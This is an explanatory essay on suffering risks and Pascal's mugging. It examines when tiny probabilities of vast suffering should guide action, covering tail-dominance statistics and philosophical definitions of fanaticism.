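# Worst-case suffering and Pascalian fanaticism: when small probabilities should guide action

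## Suffering risks, expected value and Pascal's mugging

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an outcome that contains vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Researchers' examples include cruelty under a permanent dictatorship, animal farming on many planets, and computer-based minds that suffer without anyone noticing. Fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing such risks, according to *‘S-risks’*, a profile by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

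Many people who give priority to preventing the worst cases of suffering think those cases are unlikely, but prioritize them because so much suffering is at stake. Critics say this is the same reasoning as in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a man hands his wallet to a stranger who has promised him an absurdly large reward. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how unlikely the worst cases are, and on how a sensible person should respond to very small chances of very bad outcomes.

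### What counts as a suffering risk

Definitions of suffering risks (s-risks) agree that the suffering must be vast but set different thresholds. The most common definition compares it with past suffering. Daniel (2017), in the conference talk *S-risks*, described severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all that Earth has seen so far. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, uses nearly the same wording and adds that an outcome counts even if it contains many fortunate lives alongside the horrible ones. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, instead requires suffering to exceed its current level by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Factory farming therefore does not qualify, although meat production was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, as DiGiovanni reports in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*.

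Some people reserve the term "s-risk" for outcomes worse than human extinction. Daniel presents s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction removes everything of value, while an s-risk in Daniel's sense would also add a great deal of disvalue and could affect all sentient life in the universe.

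The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) requires an s-risk to involve "cosmically significant" suffering, meaning significant relative to the expected future suffering that present or later actions could influence. One of its examples is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. That is an s-risk but hardly an existential risk, since there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. An odd consequence of this relative definition is that someone who comes to expect far more suffering in the future may have to stop counting some events as s-risks, even though the events themselves haven't changed.

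The probability of an s-risk depends on how the term is defined, so two people who expect exactly the same future can give very different probabilities. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well hold vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, especially if there are many more individuals leading a variety of lives. Yet it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself. A huge and mostly happy civilisation with a small miserable minority could easily contain that much suffering, but only someone who thinks happiness cannot make up for suffering of that kind would call it worse than extinction.

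Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. An agential s-risk comes from agents who intend harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat in a conflict. An incidental s-risk is a by-product of some other aim, as the misery in factory farms is a by-product of producing meat cheaply. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals living and dying painfully on a great many planets.

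### Expected value

An outcome is one way things might turn out. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a town must choose between two ways of treating its water. The old method is certain to cause 5 years of illness in total across all residents. The new one has a 1 in 100 chance of contamination that causes 1,000 years of illness, and otherwise causes none. The expected value of the old method is −5, and that of the new one is 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 0 = −10. A town that maximises expected value keeps the old method, even though the new one would turn out better 99 times in 100.

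The same arithmetic applies to prevention. If an engineer can halve the chance of contamination under the new method, to 1 in 200, expected illness drops from 10 years to 5. The expected benefit is the change in probability multiplied by the size of the harm. People can easily confuse a small change in a probability with a small probability. A peace campaigner might lower the chance of a war by only one in a million, from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent, even though the war is not a remote possibility.

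*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) divides the case for that focus into three premises: that altruists should try to improve the long-term future, that avoiding severe suffering should take priority over other goals, and that the most effective way to reduce expected suffering is to guard against particularly bad outcomes. The third premise relies on expected value. Present suffering is horrible, but a very bad future could contain many orders of magnitude more of it, so even a modest chance of such a future can account for most of the expected suffering.

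### Pascal's mugging

The trouble is that a large enough value can make up for any probability, however small. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this with a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

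The calculation depends on how strongly one disbelieves the stranger. Yudkowsky considered an agent that sets its probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Hypotheses that require shorter computer programs start out more probable, and each additional binary digit of program halves the probability. A program that computes 3↑↑↑↑3 is short, although the number is too large to picture, so the count of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose an extra arrow lengthens the program by ten binary digits, which lowers the probability by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. Going from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 raises the number of victims by a factor of about 280 billion, and each later arrow raises it by a vastly larger factor.

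Yudkowsky had no solution, but he would sooner have questioned his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger. He worried that an artificial agent built to follow the rule would not have the same doubts.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise and used manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, for his wallet. In exchange, he offers to return tomorrow with double its contents, then raises the offer to ten times, then 2,000 times. Pascal reasonably refuses. He puts the chance of receiving the tenfold return, 100 livres, at perhaps 1 in 1,000, and the chance of receiving 20,000 livres far lower.

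The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers, and will use them to keep any promise however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be an even trade, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18):

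10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics, and hands over the wallet.

Both stories run on the same argument:

1. The agent ranks options by expected value.
2. Value has no upper or lower limit: twice as many happy days are twice as good, and twice as many deaths twice as bad, at any scale.
3. The agent thinks that paying changes the probability of the huge outcome in the right direction, by some amount p greater than zero.
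4. The mugger can name an outcome so large that p multiplied by its size exceeds the contents of the wallet.

Anyone who refuses to pay must reject at least one of the four. The last is open to question, because in ordinary life bigger promises are less credible, as Pascal saw with the 20,000 livres. If credibility always fell in proportion to size, the mugger would gain nothing by raising the figure. Bostrom avoids this problem by having Pascal name a single probability that covers every promise, and Yudkowsky avoids it by relying on the short programs. The possibility that the mugger will do the opposite of what he threatens doesn't settle the matter either, because unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, a difference too small to measure becomes decisive once it is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

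Pascal's mugging takes its name from Pascal's wager, which is a different argument. Pascal reasoned that belief in God is worth its sacrifices because it brings a chance of infinite happiness, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. But infinite values undermine this comparison, because a 1 per cent chance of heaven then has the same expected value as a 99 per cent chance. Rival gods with opposite demands also offer infinite rewards. One example is the "Professor God" of Yudkowsky's post, who admits only atheists to heaven. One can easily argue that these rewards cancel out.

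Someone who rejects the wager because infinite value makes no sense must therefore still answer the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal raises this doubt about infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Some retellings omit this distinction. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, the stranger promises an infinite amount of money, which turns the mugging back into the wager. The amounts of suffering in the s-risk literature are typically astronomical but finite, so the mugging is the relevant comparison.

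### Whether the comparison is fair

Defenders of work on s-risks usually dispute that the probabilities are tiny, rather than trying to solve Pascal's mugging. "This is not Pascal's wager!", Daniel told the audience in 2017, arguing that worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and a good deal of knowledge about how the world works, whereas the wager rests on one arbitrarily selected collection of ancient books. On that basis, Daniel judged s-risks to be not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before, and that new technology and larger populations could increase its scale.

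It also points out that such an outcome could come about by many separate routes, which makes it more likely than any single route would suggest. Ten independent routes with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each give a combined chance of almost 1 in 100. But if each has a chance of 1 in 10^20, the combined chance is still only about 1 in 10^19. Counting routes therefore helps someone who already has reason to think that a few of them are not absurdly improbable, and that reason has to come from precedents such as factory farming and from what technology may make possible.

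Critics suspect that the case for preventing worst-case suffering rests entirely on the size of the stakes. If an outcome is bad enough, the argument for preventing it succeeds whether its probability is 1 in 100, 1 in a billion or 1 in 10^30, so evidence about the probability hardly matters. The worry remains even when the story is realistic. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, moves Bostrom's dialogue to a present-day pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. Instead of magic, the stranger needs only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

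Some people who work on s-risks recognise the danger. Baumann writes of "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling victim to Pascalian reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and says the case for prioritising them assumes they are likely enough to matter in practice.

But a low probability alone does not make a mugging. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points to precautions against unlikely events that most people consider prudent. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, yet manufacturers design airliners to land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse failures that they will probably never see. Astronomers look out for asteroids even though the chance of a "planet killer" is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis concludes that nobody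 should dismiss a risk of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in a million, as a mugging, but allows that a probability of 10^-60 may call for a different approach. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* also says that people wrongly apply the term to any argument with high stakes, when the thought experiment requires a minuscule probability as well.

Two invented risks bring the disagreement to a point:

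| Chance | Suffering if it happens | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^20 years | 10^17 years |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^37 years | 10^17 years |

For scale, 10^20 years is about 160 million times the combined lifespans of 8 billion people who each live to 80. The larger harm is 10^17 times the smaller one, which exactly offsets its lower probability. An agent who maximises expected value and can remove only one of these risks therefore has no preference between them. If the larger harm were 10^38 years instead of 10^37, the agent would have to remove the remote risk and leave the 1-in-1,000 risk in place.

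Many people will balk at acting on a chance of 1 in 10^20. Engineers and insurers routinely deal with chances of 1 in 1,000, but nothing in our experience compares to a chance this small. If someone had run that risk once every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 times, the chance of its ever having come true would still be only about 0.4 per cent.

Part of the unease may be about evidence. A commenter on Lewis's post proposed that a tiny probability is Pascalian only when it lacks solid support. A one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction through a new asteroid-tracking programme would be worth acting on if it came from good astronomical data, whereas a made-up figure could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to lower the estimate to account for weak evidence and then take the result at face value. Such an error would matter here, because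 if the remote outcome really has a chance of 1 in 10^23, its expected suffering is a thousand times smaller than the table shows. It is hard to imagine an observation that could distinguish the two figures.

However, this explanation does not apply if we stipulate that both probabilities in the table are correct. Someone who still wants to put the 1-in-1,000 risk first has to explain why its higher probability should count twice, once in the multiplication and again afterwards.

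## When rare outcomes hold most of the expected suffering

The two invented risks, of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10^20, had equal expected suffering by design, but real risks need not be equal. Whether rare outcomes hold most of the expected suffering depends on how quickly outcomes become less probable as they become worse, across all the ways the future could go.

Tail dominance is the condition in which a small fraction of outcomes, the worst ones, accounts for most of the expected suffering. Tobias Baumann uses the term "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" for the claim that this condition holds.

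### Measuring tail dominance

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann offers a way to measure the share of expected suffering due to the worst outcomes. Baumann ranks every possible future from the most suffering to the least, and takes futures from the top until their probabilities add up to some fraction q, such as 1 per cent. The share due to this worst fraction is the expected suffering from those futures divided by the expected suffering from all possible futures.

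Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. One contains 200 years of suffering and the other 99 contain one year each. The worst 1 per cent then holds 200/299 of the expected suffering, or 67 per cent.

Any cutoff is arbitrary, as Baumann admits. One suggested cutoff requires the worst 1 per cent of outcomes to hold more than half of the expected suffering, and another requires the worst 5 per cent to hold more than 80 per cent. The example meets the first but not the second, since its worst 5 per cent holds only 68 per cent.

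Another option is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 as suffering becomes concentrated in a tiny fraction of futures. Baumann suggests 0.75 as a threshold. For comparison, the Gini coefficient of global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

Baumann then looks at some standard probability distributions. In a bell curve, extreme outcomes contribute little. The exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and a parameter σ (sigma) sets the spread. Moving up by one standard deviation multiplies the quantity by about 2.7 if σ is 1, 7.4 if σ is 2 and 20 if σ is 3. The log-normal distribution's Gini coefficient is 0.52 at σ = 1 and 0.84 at σ = 2.

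In a Pareto distribution, the probability that an outcome is worse than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the mildest possible outcome and a is the Pareto index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The Gini coefficient is 1/(2a − 1), so it passes 0.75 once a falls below about 1.17. Baumann judges distributions this unequal to be not especially common but not unheard of.

### How much the rarest outcomes contribute

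The Pareto distribution has a convenient property. The average of all outcomes beyond any cut-off is a/(a − 1) times the cut-off, provided a is greater than 1. If h is the cut-off for the worst fraction q, then (m/h)^a = q, so h = m × q^(−1/a). The overall average is a/(a − 1) times m, which gives:

share of the worst q = q × h/m = q^(1 − 1/a)

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive the same formula while studying how to measure the share of wealth held by the richest. For a log-normal distribution, the share is Φ(σ − z), where the worst fraction q lies beyond z standard deviations and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

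These formulas give the following shares of expected suffering:

| Distribution | Gini | Worst 1 in 100 | Worst 1 in 1,000 | Worst 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.50 | 6% | 0.8% | 0.000002% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 2% | 0.00003% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 14% | 0.003% |
| Log-normal, σ = 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 46% | 0.14% |
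| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% | 53% | 15% |

In a log-normal distribution with σ = 3, a clear case of tail dominance, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes hold three-quarters of the expected suffering. The worst 1 in a billion hold only about a seven-hundredth of it. Someone with these beliefs therefore has good reason to worry about futures with a 1 in 1,000 chance, but almost none to worry about those with a 1 in a billion chance.

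Under the Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, an outcome ten times as bad is only about 12.6 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in severity contributes 79 per cent as much expected suffering as the one before. The contributions shrink so slowly that the worst 1 in a billion outcomes still account for 15 per cent of expected suffering, and the worst 1 in 10^20 for 1.5 per cent. At an index of 1.01, the worst 1 in 10^20 account for 63 per cent. At 1.5, an outcome ten times as bad is 32 times as rare, and the contributions shrink quickly.

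The Gini coefficient does not reliably distinguish these cases. It is almost the same for a log-normal with σ = 2 and a Pareto with a = 1.1, but the worst 1 in a billion outcomes hold nearly 5,000 times as large a share of expected suffering in the Pareto case.

Tail dominance is therefore a claim about a probability distribution and doesn't settle how anyone should choose. Fanaticism is a view about choice: for any probability, however small, some outcome is good or bad enough that this chance of it outweighs any modest certainty. A person can accept either without the other. Someone who believes that suffering follows a log-normal distribution with σ = 3, but refuses on principle to consider the worst 1-in-a-billion outcomes, ignores 0.14 per cent of the expected suffering and still puts worst cases first. A fanatic might think that suffering follows an exponential distribution, so that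 rare outcomes hardly matter in practice, but would still accept a certain harm to avoid a 1-in-10^20 chance of something bad enough.

Nobody knows the right index for future suffering, and uncertainty about it makes the tail heavier. Taleb and Douady prove that a mixture of Pareto distributions with equal averages gives the worst outcomes at least the average of their shares in the separate distributions. Suppose someone thinks the index is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9, with the same expected suffering in both cases. At the average index of 1.5, the worst 1 in a billion outcomes would account for 0.1 per cent of expected suffering. In the mixture, they account for at least 7.6 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the index is 1.1.

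Past events may not correct the error, because samples tend to miss the rarest cases. At an index of 1.1, the top 1 per cent holds 66 per cent of the total, but in Taleb and Douady's simulations its average share was only 41 per cent in samples of 1,000, and still only 61 per cent in samples of 100 million.

### Wars, disasters and crime

Baumann asks whether the worst cases account for most of the harm from other bad things, as a starting point for thinking about future suffering. War is the strongest example. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of 7,900 battle deaths for wars between states since 1823. The Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle, about 2,100 times as many. Baumann finds it plausible, though not completely obvious, that people who want to reduce the harm from war should focus on the worst wars.

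The worst wars are not remote possibilities, however. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimates a 43 per cent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century, assuming that the rate and severity of wars follow past patterns. One can therefore prioritise preventing such a war without relying on tiny probabilities.

Deaths from natural disasters look similar. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016) found in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* that the largest death tolls from both follow power laws, the pattern in the tail of a Pareto distribution, with similar exponents. *Inequality in Death from Social Conflicts* (2018) puts the Gini coefficient of deaths across earthquakes at about 0.94, with roughly 5 per cent of earthquakes causing 95 per cent of the deaths. The coefficient is much lower for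 Richter magnitude, as one would expect from a logarithmic scale, which compresses large differences.

Baumann thinks it is right to focus on severe disasters, but observes that people seem to pay little attention to very extreme ones that are conceivable, such as an earthquake that kills half the population.

Baumann is unsure whether the worst crimes do the most harm overall, and notes that police forces spend much, but not all, of their resources on them. Some estimates attribute more of the cost of crime to the worst offences than this suggests. Ayres and Bhatty's *Using Dollar Severity Weights To Assess the Aggregate Victimization Costs of Crime* estimates that murder made up about 0.15 per cent of the crimes in FBI statistics between 1977 and 2006 but 65 per cent of the total cost. For England and Wales, *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* attributes just over 70 per cent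 of the cost of crimes against individuals to violent crimes, which were 35 per cent of the number. These results depend heavily on the price researchers put on a death.

Preventing rare crimes also differs from preventing rare futures. Murders are a small fraction of crimes, but they happen every year, and a police force that prevents some of them can expect to see the results. There will be only one future, so someone who works to prevent the worst 1 per cent of futures has a 99 per cent chance of working against something that was never going to happen.

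### When the average is infinite

Some of these tails are heavier than any in the table. Clauset's fit to the 51 largest wars corresponds to a Pareto index of about 0.53. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, counted civilian as well as military deaths, and estimated an index of about 0.67. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents.

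At an index of exactly 1, an outcome ten times as bad is ten times as rare. Every tenfold step up in severity adds the same amount to the average, and since the steps never end, the average is infinite. Below 1, each step adds more than the last. Any observed set of events still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average is not a reliable guide to the next set, because a single huge event can change it drastically. As the number of events grows, the worst 1 per cent's share of the total severity approaches 100 per cent.

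An infinite expectation raises the same problem as Pascal's wager, because even halving the probability of every bad outcome would not lower it. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate policy draws on a similar difficulty. Even if someone gives an index of 1 or below only a 1 per cent chance, the overall expectation is still infinite unless they set a limit on how bad things can get.

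No war can kill more people than exist, and Cirillo and Taleb use this limit to calculate a finite average death toll. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, the calculated average is still about twice the recorded average.

A ceiling also limits how much the rarest outcomes can contribute to the expected total. If the worst possible outcome is R times as bad as the average, the worst fraction q of outcomes accounts for at most q times R of that total. Cirillo and Taleb put the average for these large conflicts at about 37 million deaths, and the ceiling of 7.2 billion is about 195 times as high. The worst 1 in a billion of such conflicts therefore accounts for at most 0.00002 per cent of expected deaths.

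Even with the ceiling, rare outcomes can still hold most of the expected suffering. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, truncated where outcomes are a million times as bad as the mildest, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes hold 91 per cent of the expected suffering and the worst 1 in 1,000 hold half. The worst 1 in a billion hold only one millionth. For a 1-in-10^20 chance to hold even 1 per cent of the expected suffering, some outcome must be at least 10^18 times as bad as the average.

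Historical data can't settle how likely such extreme outcomes are. According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, few real-world quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and a log-normal fits some highly skewed ones better. With only 95 wars in Clauset's data, a Pareto and a log-normal could fit about equally well and still imply enormously different sizes for a war with a 1 in a billion chance.

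### A fat tail can still be wide

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding argues that even if the worst cases hold most of the expected suffering, they may be numerous and varied. He rejects the idea that most expected suffering must come from "a few rare scenarios where things go very wrong".

Vinding's first example is income in the United States. In the 2019 figures he uses, the top 1 per cent of earners received about 6 per cent of the total, and it took the top 20 per cent to reach half. Other measures show more concentration. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) puts the top 1 per cent of households at 18 per cent of income before transfers and taxes, including capital gains, which is still far from half.

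Wealth is more unequal. In 2007 the top 1 per cent of Americans owned 35 per cent of it and the next 4 per cent owned another 27 per cent, while the bottom 60 per cent had less than 5 per cent. The top 1 per cent's share has not changed much since. It was 31.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. If future suffering followed this pattern, Vinding says, it would make sense to pay little attention to the mildest scenarios. That would still leave far more than a handful of the worst to consider, just as the richest 1 per cent of Americans are more than three million people who made their money in many different industries.

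Word frequencies are even more extreme. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for around 7 per cent of the text and "of" for 3.5 per cent. Half of the text consists of 135 different words, or 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary. But an agenda covering 135 sources of suffering would not be narrow. Vinding argues that a set can be a small share of all the possibilities and still be large in absolute terms.

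The examples show that even if the worst 1 per cent of outcomes holds most of the expected suffering, we need further evidence to conclude that one particular scenario does. They don't show that future suffering is actually spread out as it is in the examples. Baumann agrees that the further evidence is needed, and credits Vinding with the observation that betting on one specific catastrophe overlooks the unknown ways things could go badly. Whether a broad or a narrow approach prevents more suffering is a separate, practical question.

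Variety also makes each source of suffering less likely. If the worst 1 per cent of futures were divided equally among 135 sources, each source would have a chance of about 1 in 13,500. That is low, but it is about 700 billion times the chance that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gave the mugger of keeping his promise.

### Final outcomes and world states

So far an "outcome" has meant a complete future, including all the suffering in it. Baumann doubts that this is the most useful definition. The amount of suffering in a complete future depends partly on how large the universe is and whether we live in a simulation. Uncertainty about these questions can make the distribution of expected suffering across outcomes extremely unequal, even if it has little to do with what anyone should do.

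Baumann therefore prefers to look at the state of the world at some point in time, for instance when civilisation has stabilised. A description of that state would include which values are powerful, how much the main actors cooperate and how advanced their technology is. Baumann then assigns each state the amount of suffering we would expect from it today, averaged over the big questions we can't answer.

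Whether we find tail dominance can depend on whether we rank complete futures or world states. Suppose that civilisation is equally likely to end up cooperative or hostile, and that a hostile civilisation causes three times as much suffering. Suppose also a 1-in-1,000 chance that the universe is a million times larger than we think, with a million times as much suffering in either case. If we rank complete futures, the worst 1 in 1,000 holds 99.9 per cent of the expected suffering. If we rank world states, the hostile state, which has a probability of one half, holds 75 per cent, so there is no tail dominance.

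In this example, the second description is the better guide. The large universe multiplies the stakes equally in both states, so it gives no reason to do anything except make the hostile outcome less likely. But averaging can hide a Pascalian argument. If the remote hypothesis affected only one of the two states, it could decide which looked worse. The difference would look ordinary in a table of world states, which wouldn't show that it came from a tiny probability.

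For world states, Baumann concludes that common sense and the comparisons with war, disasters and crime give some support to focusing on the worst cases, but that the special reasons for expecting future suffering to be more lopsided are not very strong. Baumann would devote a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. Baumann thinks tail dominance is more likely for complete futures.

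A stronger conclusion may be justified. Baumann proposes a log-normal model but does not fix σ, and is not sure that expected suffering varies between world states by more than about six orders of magnitude. Even if it varies by only that much, with the range covering the middle 95 per cent of a log-normal distribution, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1 per cent of world states holds 88 per cent of the expected suffering. If the range covers the middle 99.7 per cent, σ is about 2.3 and the worst 1 per cent holds 49 per cent, just short of Baumann's first threshold. In both cases, the worst one-billionth of world states holds less than 1 per cent.

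Even if the worst futures hold most of the expected suffering, that doesn't settle how much effort they deserve, because effort should go where it reduces the most suffering. Baumann points out that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there. If nothing we do now can make those futures less likely or less severe, we should work on others.

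## What makes a choice fanatical

Fanaticism is a view about how far larger stakes can make up for smaller probabilities, and philosophers have defined it in several ways.

### The definition

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, compares two prospects:

- Safe: value v for certain
- Risky: value V with probability ε, and otherwise 0

Fanaticism is the view that for every probability ε above zero and every finite v, some finite V is large enough to make Risky better than Safe. In symbols, with ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is some" and ≻ for "is better than":

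∀ε > 0, ∀v, ∃V: Risky ≻ Safe

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research that might someday allow blissful minds to run on positronium, an exotic form of matter. A fanatic must fund the research if it could create enough blissful lives, even if its chance of success is only 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive but defends it.

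Negative fanaticism is the same view about bad outcomes. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, defines it as the view that for every probability p above zero and every finite loss −u, there is a loss −U so large that a chance p of −U, and otherwise nothing, is worse than −u for certain. A negative fanatic would let a million people suffer a year of agony to avoid a 1 in 10^100 chance of a terrible enough hell.

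Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, considers it natural, but not logically necessary, to accept both positive and negative fanaticism. If only suffering matters, no outcome is better than a world without suffering. No gamble can then be better than a guarantee of such a world, so positive fanaticism is false. Negative fanaticism may still be true, since suffering could always be worse.

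A dialogue by Kosonen shows that a fanatical choice can be the opposite of the one that minimizes suffering. Satan offers to toss a biased coin for Pascal every fifty years. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. If it ever lands heads, Satan will create a million times Graham's number of happy planets. Graham's number is far too large to write out, and the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is 1 in Graham's number. Pascal accepts, even though the almost certain result is a billion years of torture, whereas someone who cared only about suffering would refuse.

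*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives a version of fanaticism that doesn't depend on where the zero point lies. Let G be any outcome better than another outcome, B.

- Narrow positive fanaticism: for every probability p above zero, there is an outcome G* so good that a rational agent must prefer a chance of p or more of G*, and otherwise B, to G for certain.
- Narrow negative fanaticism: for every probability p above zero, there is an outcome B* so bad that a rational agent must prefer B for certain to a chance of p or more of B*, and otherwise G.

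Suppose G is a flourishing world and B is one where half the population lives in pain. A negative fanatic will choose B over a gamble that almost certainly leads to G if the gamble also carries a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad outcome.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call fanatical theories "reckless". Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls the common-sense alternative "moderate".

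### Acting on one small chance

Fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero, so acting on one particular small chance doesn't make anyone a fanatic. Russell describes Kayla, who has a slight cough that is probably an allergy but could be COVID-19, so she misses her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather. Her sacrifice was very probably pointless, but few people would call it unreasonable.

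An agent can make a much more extreme choice than this and still reject fanaticism. An agent who maximises expected value but ignores every chance below 10^-15 would accept 1,000 years of certain suffering to remove a 10^-12 chance of 10^20 years, because the expected reduction is 100 million years. But this agent would give up nothing to remove a 10^-16 chance, no matter how bad the outcome, and so is not a fanatic.

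A fanatic can decline to act on a small probability. A fanatic who maximises expected value, for example, would not accept 1,000 certain years of suffering to remove a 10^-12 chance of 10^14 years, because that would prevent only 100 years in expectation. To tell whether someone is a fanatic, we need to know what they would choose as the probability keeps shrinking and the stakes keep growing.

An agent can be fanatical without maximising expected value. Suppose an agent weighs suffering by the square root of the number of years. A 10^-12 chance of suffering then has to involve 10^24 years, rather than 10^12, to count as much as one certain year. The agent is still fanatical because, for any probability above zero, some number of years is large enough to outweigh the certain year.

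### Anti-fanaticism and the middle ground

Tarsney defines narrow anti-fanaticism as the opposite requirement. In its negative form, there must be some outcomes G and B, and some probability p above zero, such that however bad another outcome B* is, a rational agent prefers a gamble with a chance of p or less of B*, and otherwise G, to B for certain. The positive form fits the intuition that most of us would choose a happy life of 100 years over a 1 in 10^100 chance of an even better life, with instant death otherwise, no matter how good that other life might be.

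Someone who rejects fanaticism, the view that rationality requires fanatical choices, doesn't have to accept anti-fanaticism, the view that rationality forbids them. Rationality may permit fanatical choices without requiring them, a middle view that Tarsney calls permissivism.

One kind of permissivist thinks that rational people can have either preference. Another thinks that a rational person can have no preference between the two options, which is different from being indifferent. Someone exactly indifferent between a certain harm and a remote chance of hell would prefer the certain harm if it were shortened by a day. A day may make no difference to someone who can't rank the two. Tarsney favours this second kind of permissivism in the 2023 paper. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that rational people can have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but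 not the most comprehensive forms of either fanaticism or anti-fanaticism.

If permissivism is right, critics can't show that acting on a tiny chance of hell is irrational merely by showing that rationality doesn't require it. Someone who acts on that chance also has no grounds for calling everyone else irrational.

### Small probabilities and small differences in probability

The narrow definitions compare a certainty with a gamble. Tarsney thinks real-life choices seldom look like this, and contrasts two cases, shown here with a probability difference of 2 in a million.

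In what Tarsney calls an extremal choice, the large prize is almost out of reach:

| | State 1 (999,998 in a million) | State 2 (2 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In an intermediate choice, the agent has roughly an even chance of the prize either way:

| | State 1 (499,999 in a million) | State 2 (500,001 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1,000,001 | 1 |
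| Long shot | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In both tables, the long shot's expected value is higher by exactly 1 (2 versus 1 in the extremal choice, and 500,001 versus 500,000 in the intermediate one). No outcome in the second table is improbable. An agent who takes the long shot there gives up a sure gain of 1 to raise the chance of the prize from 49.9999 to 50.0001 per cent. Tarsney expects anyone who finds the long shot fanatical in the first table to feel the same about the second.

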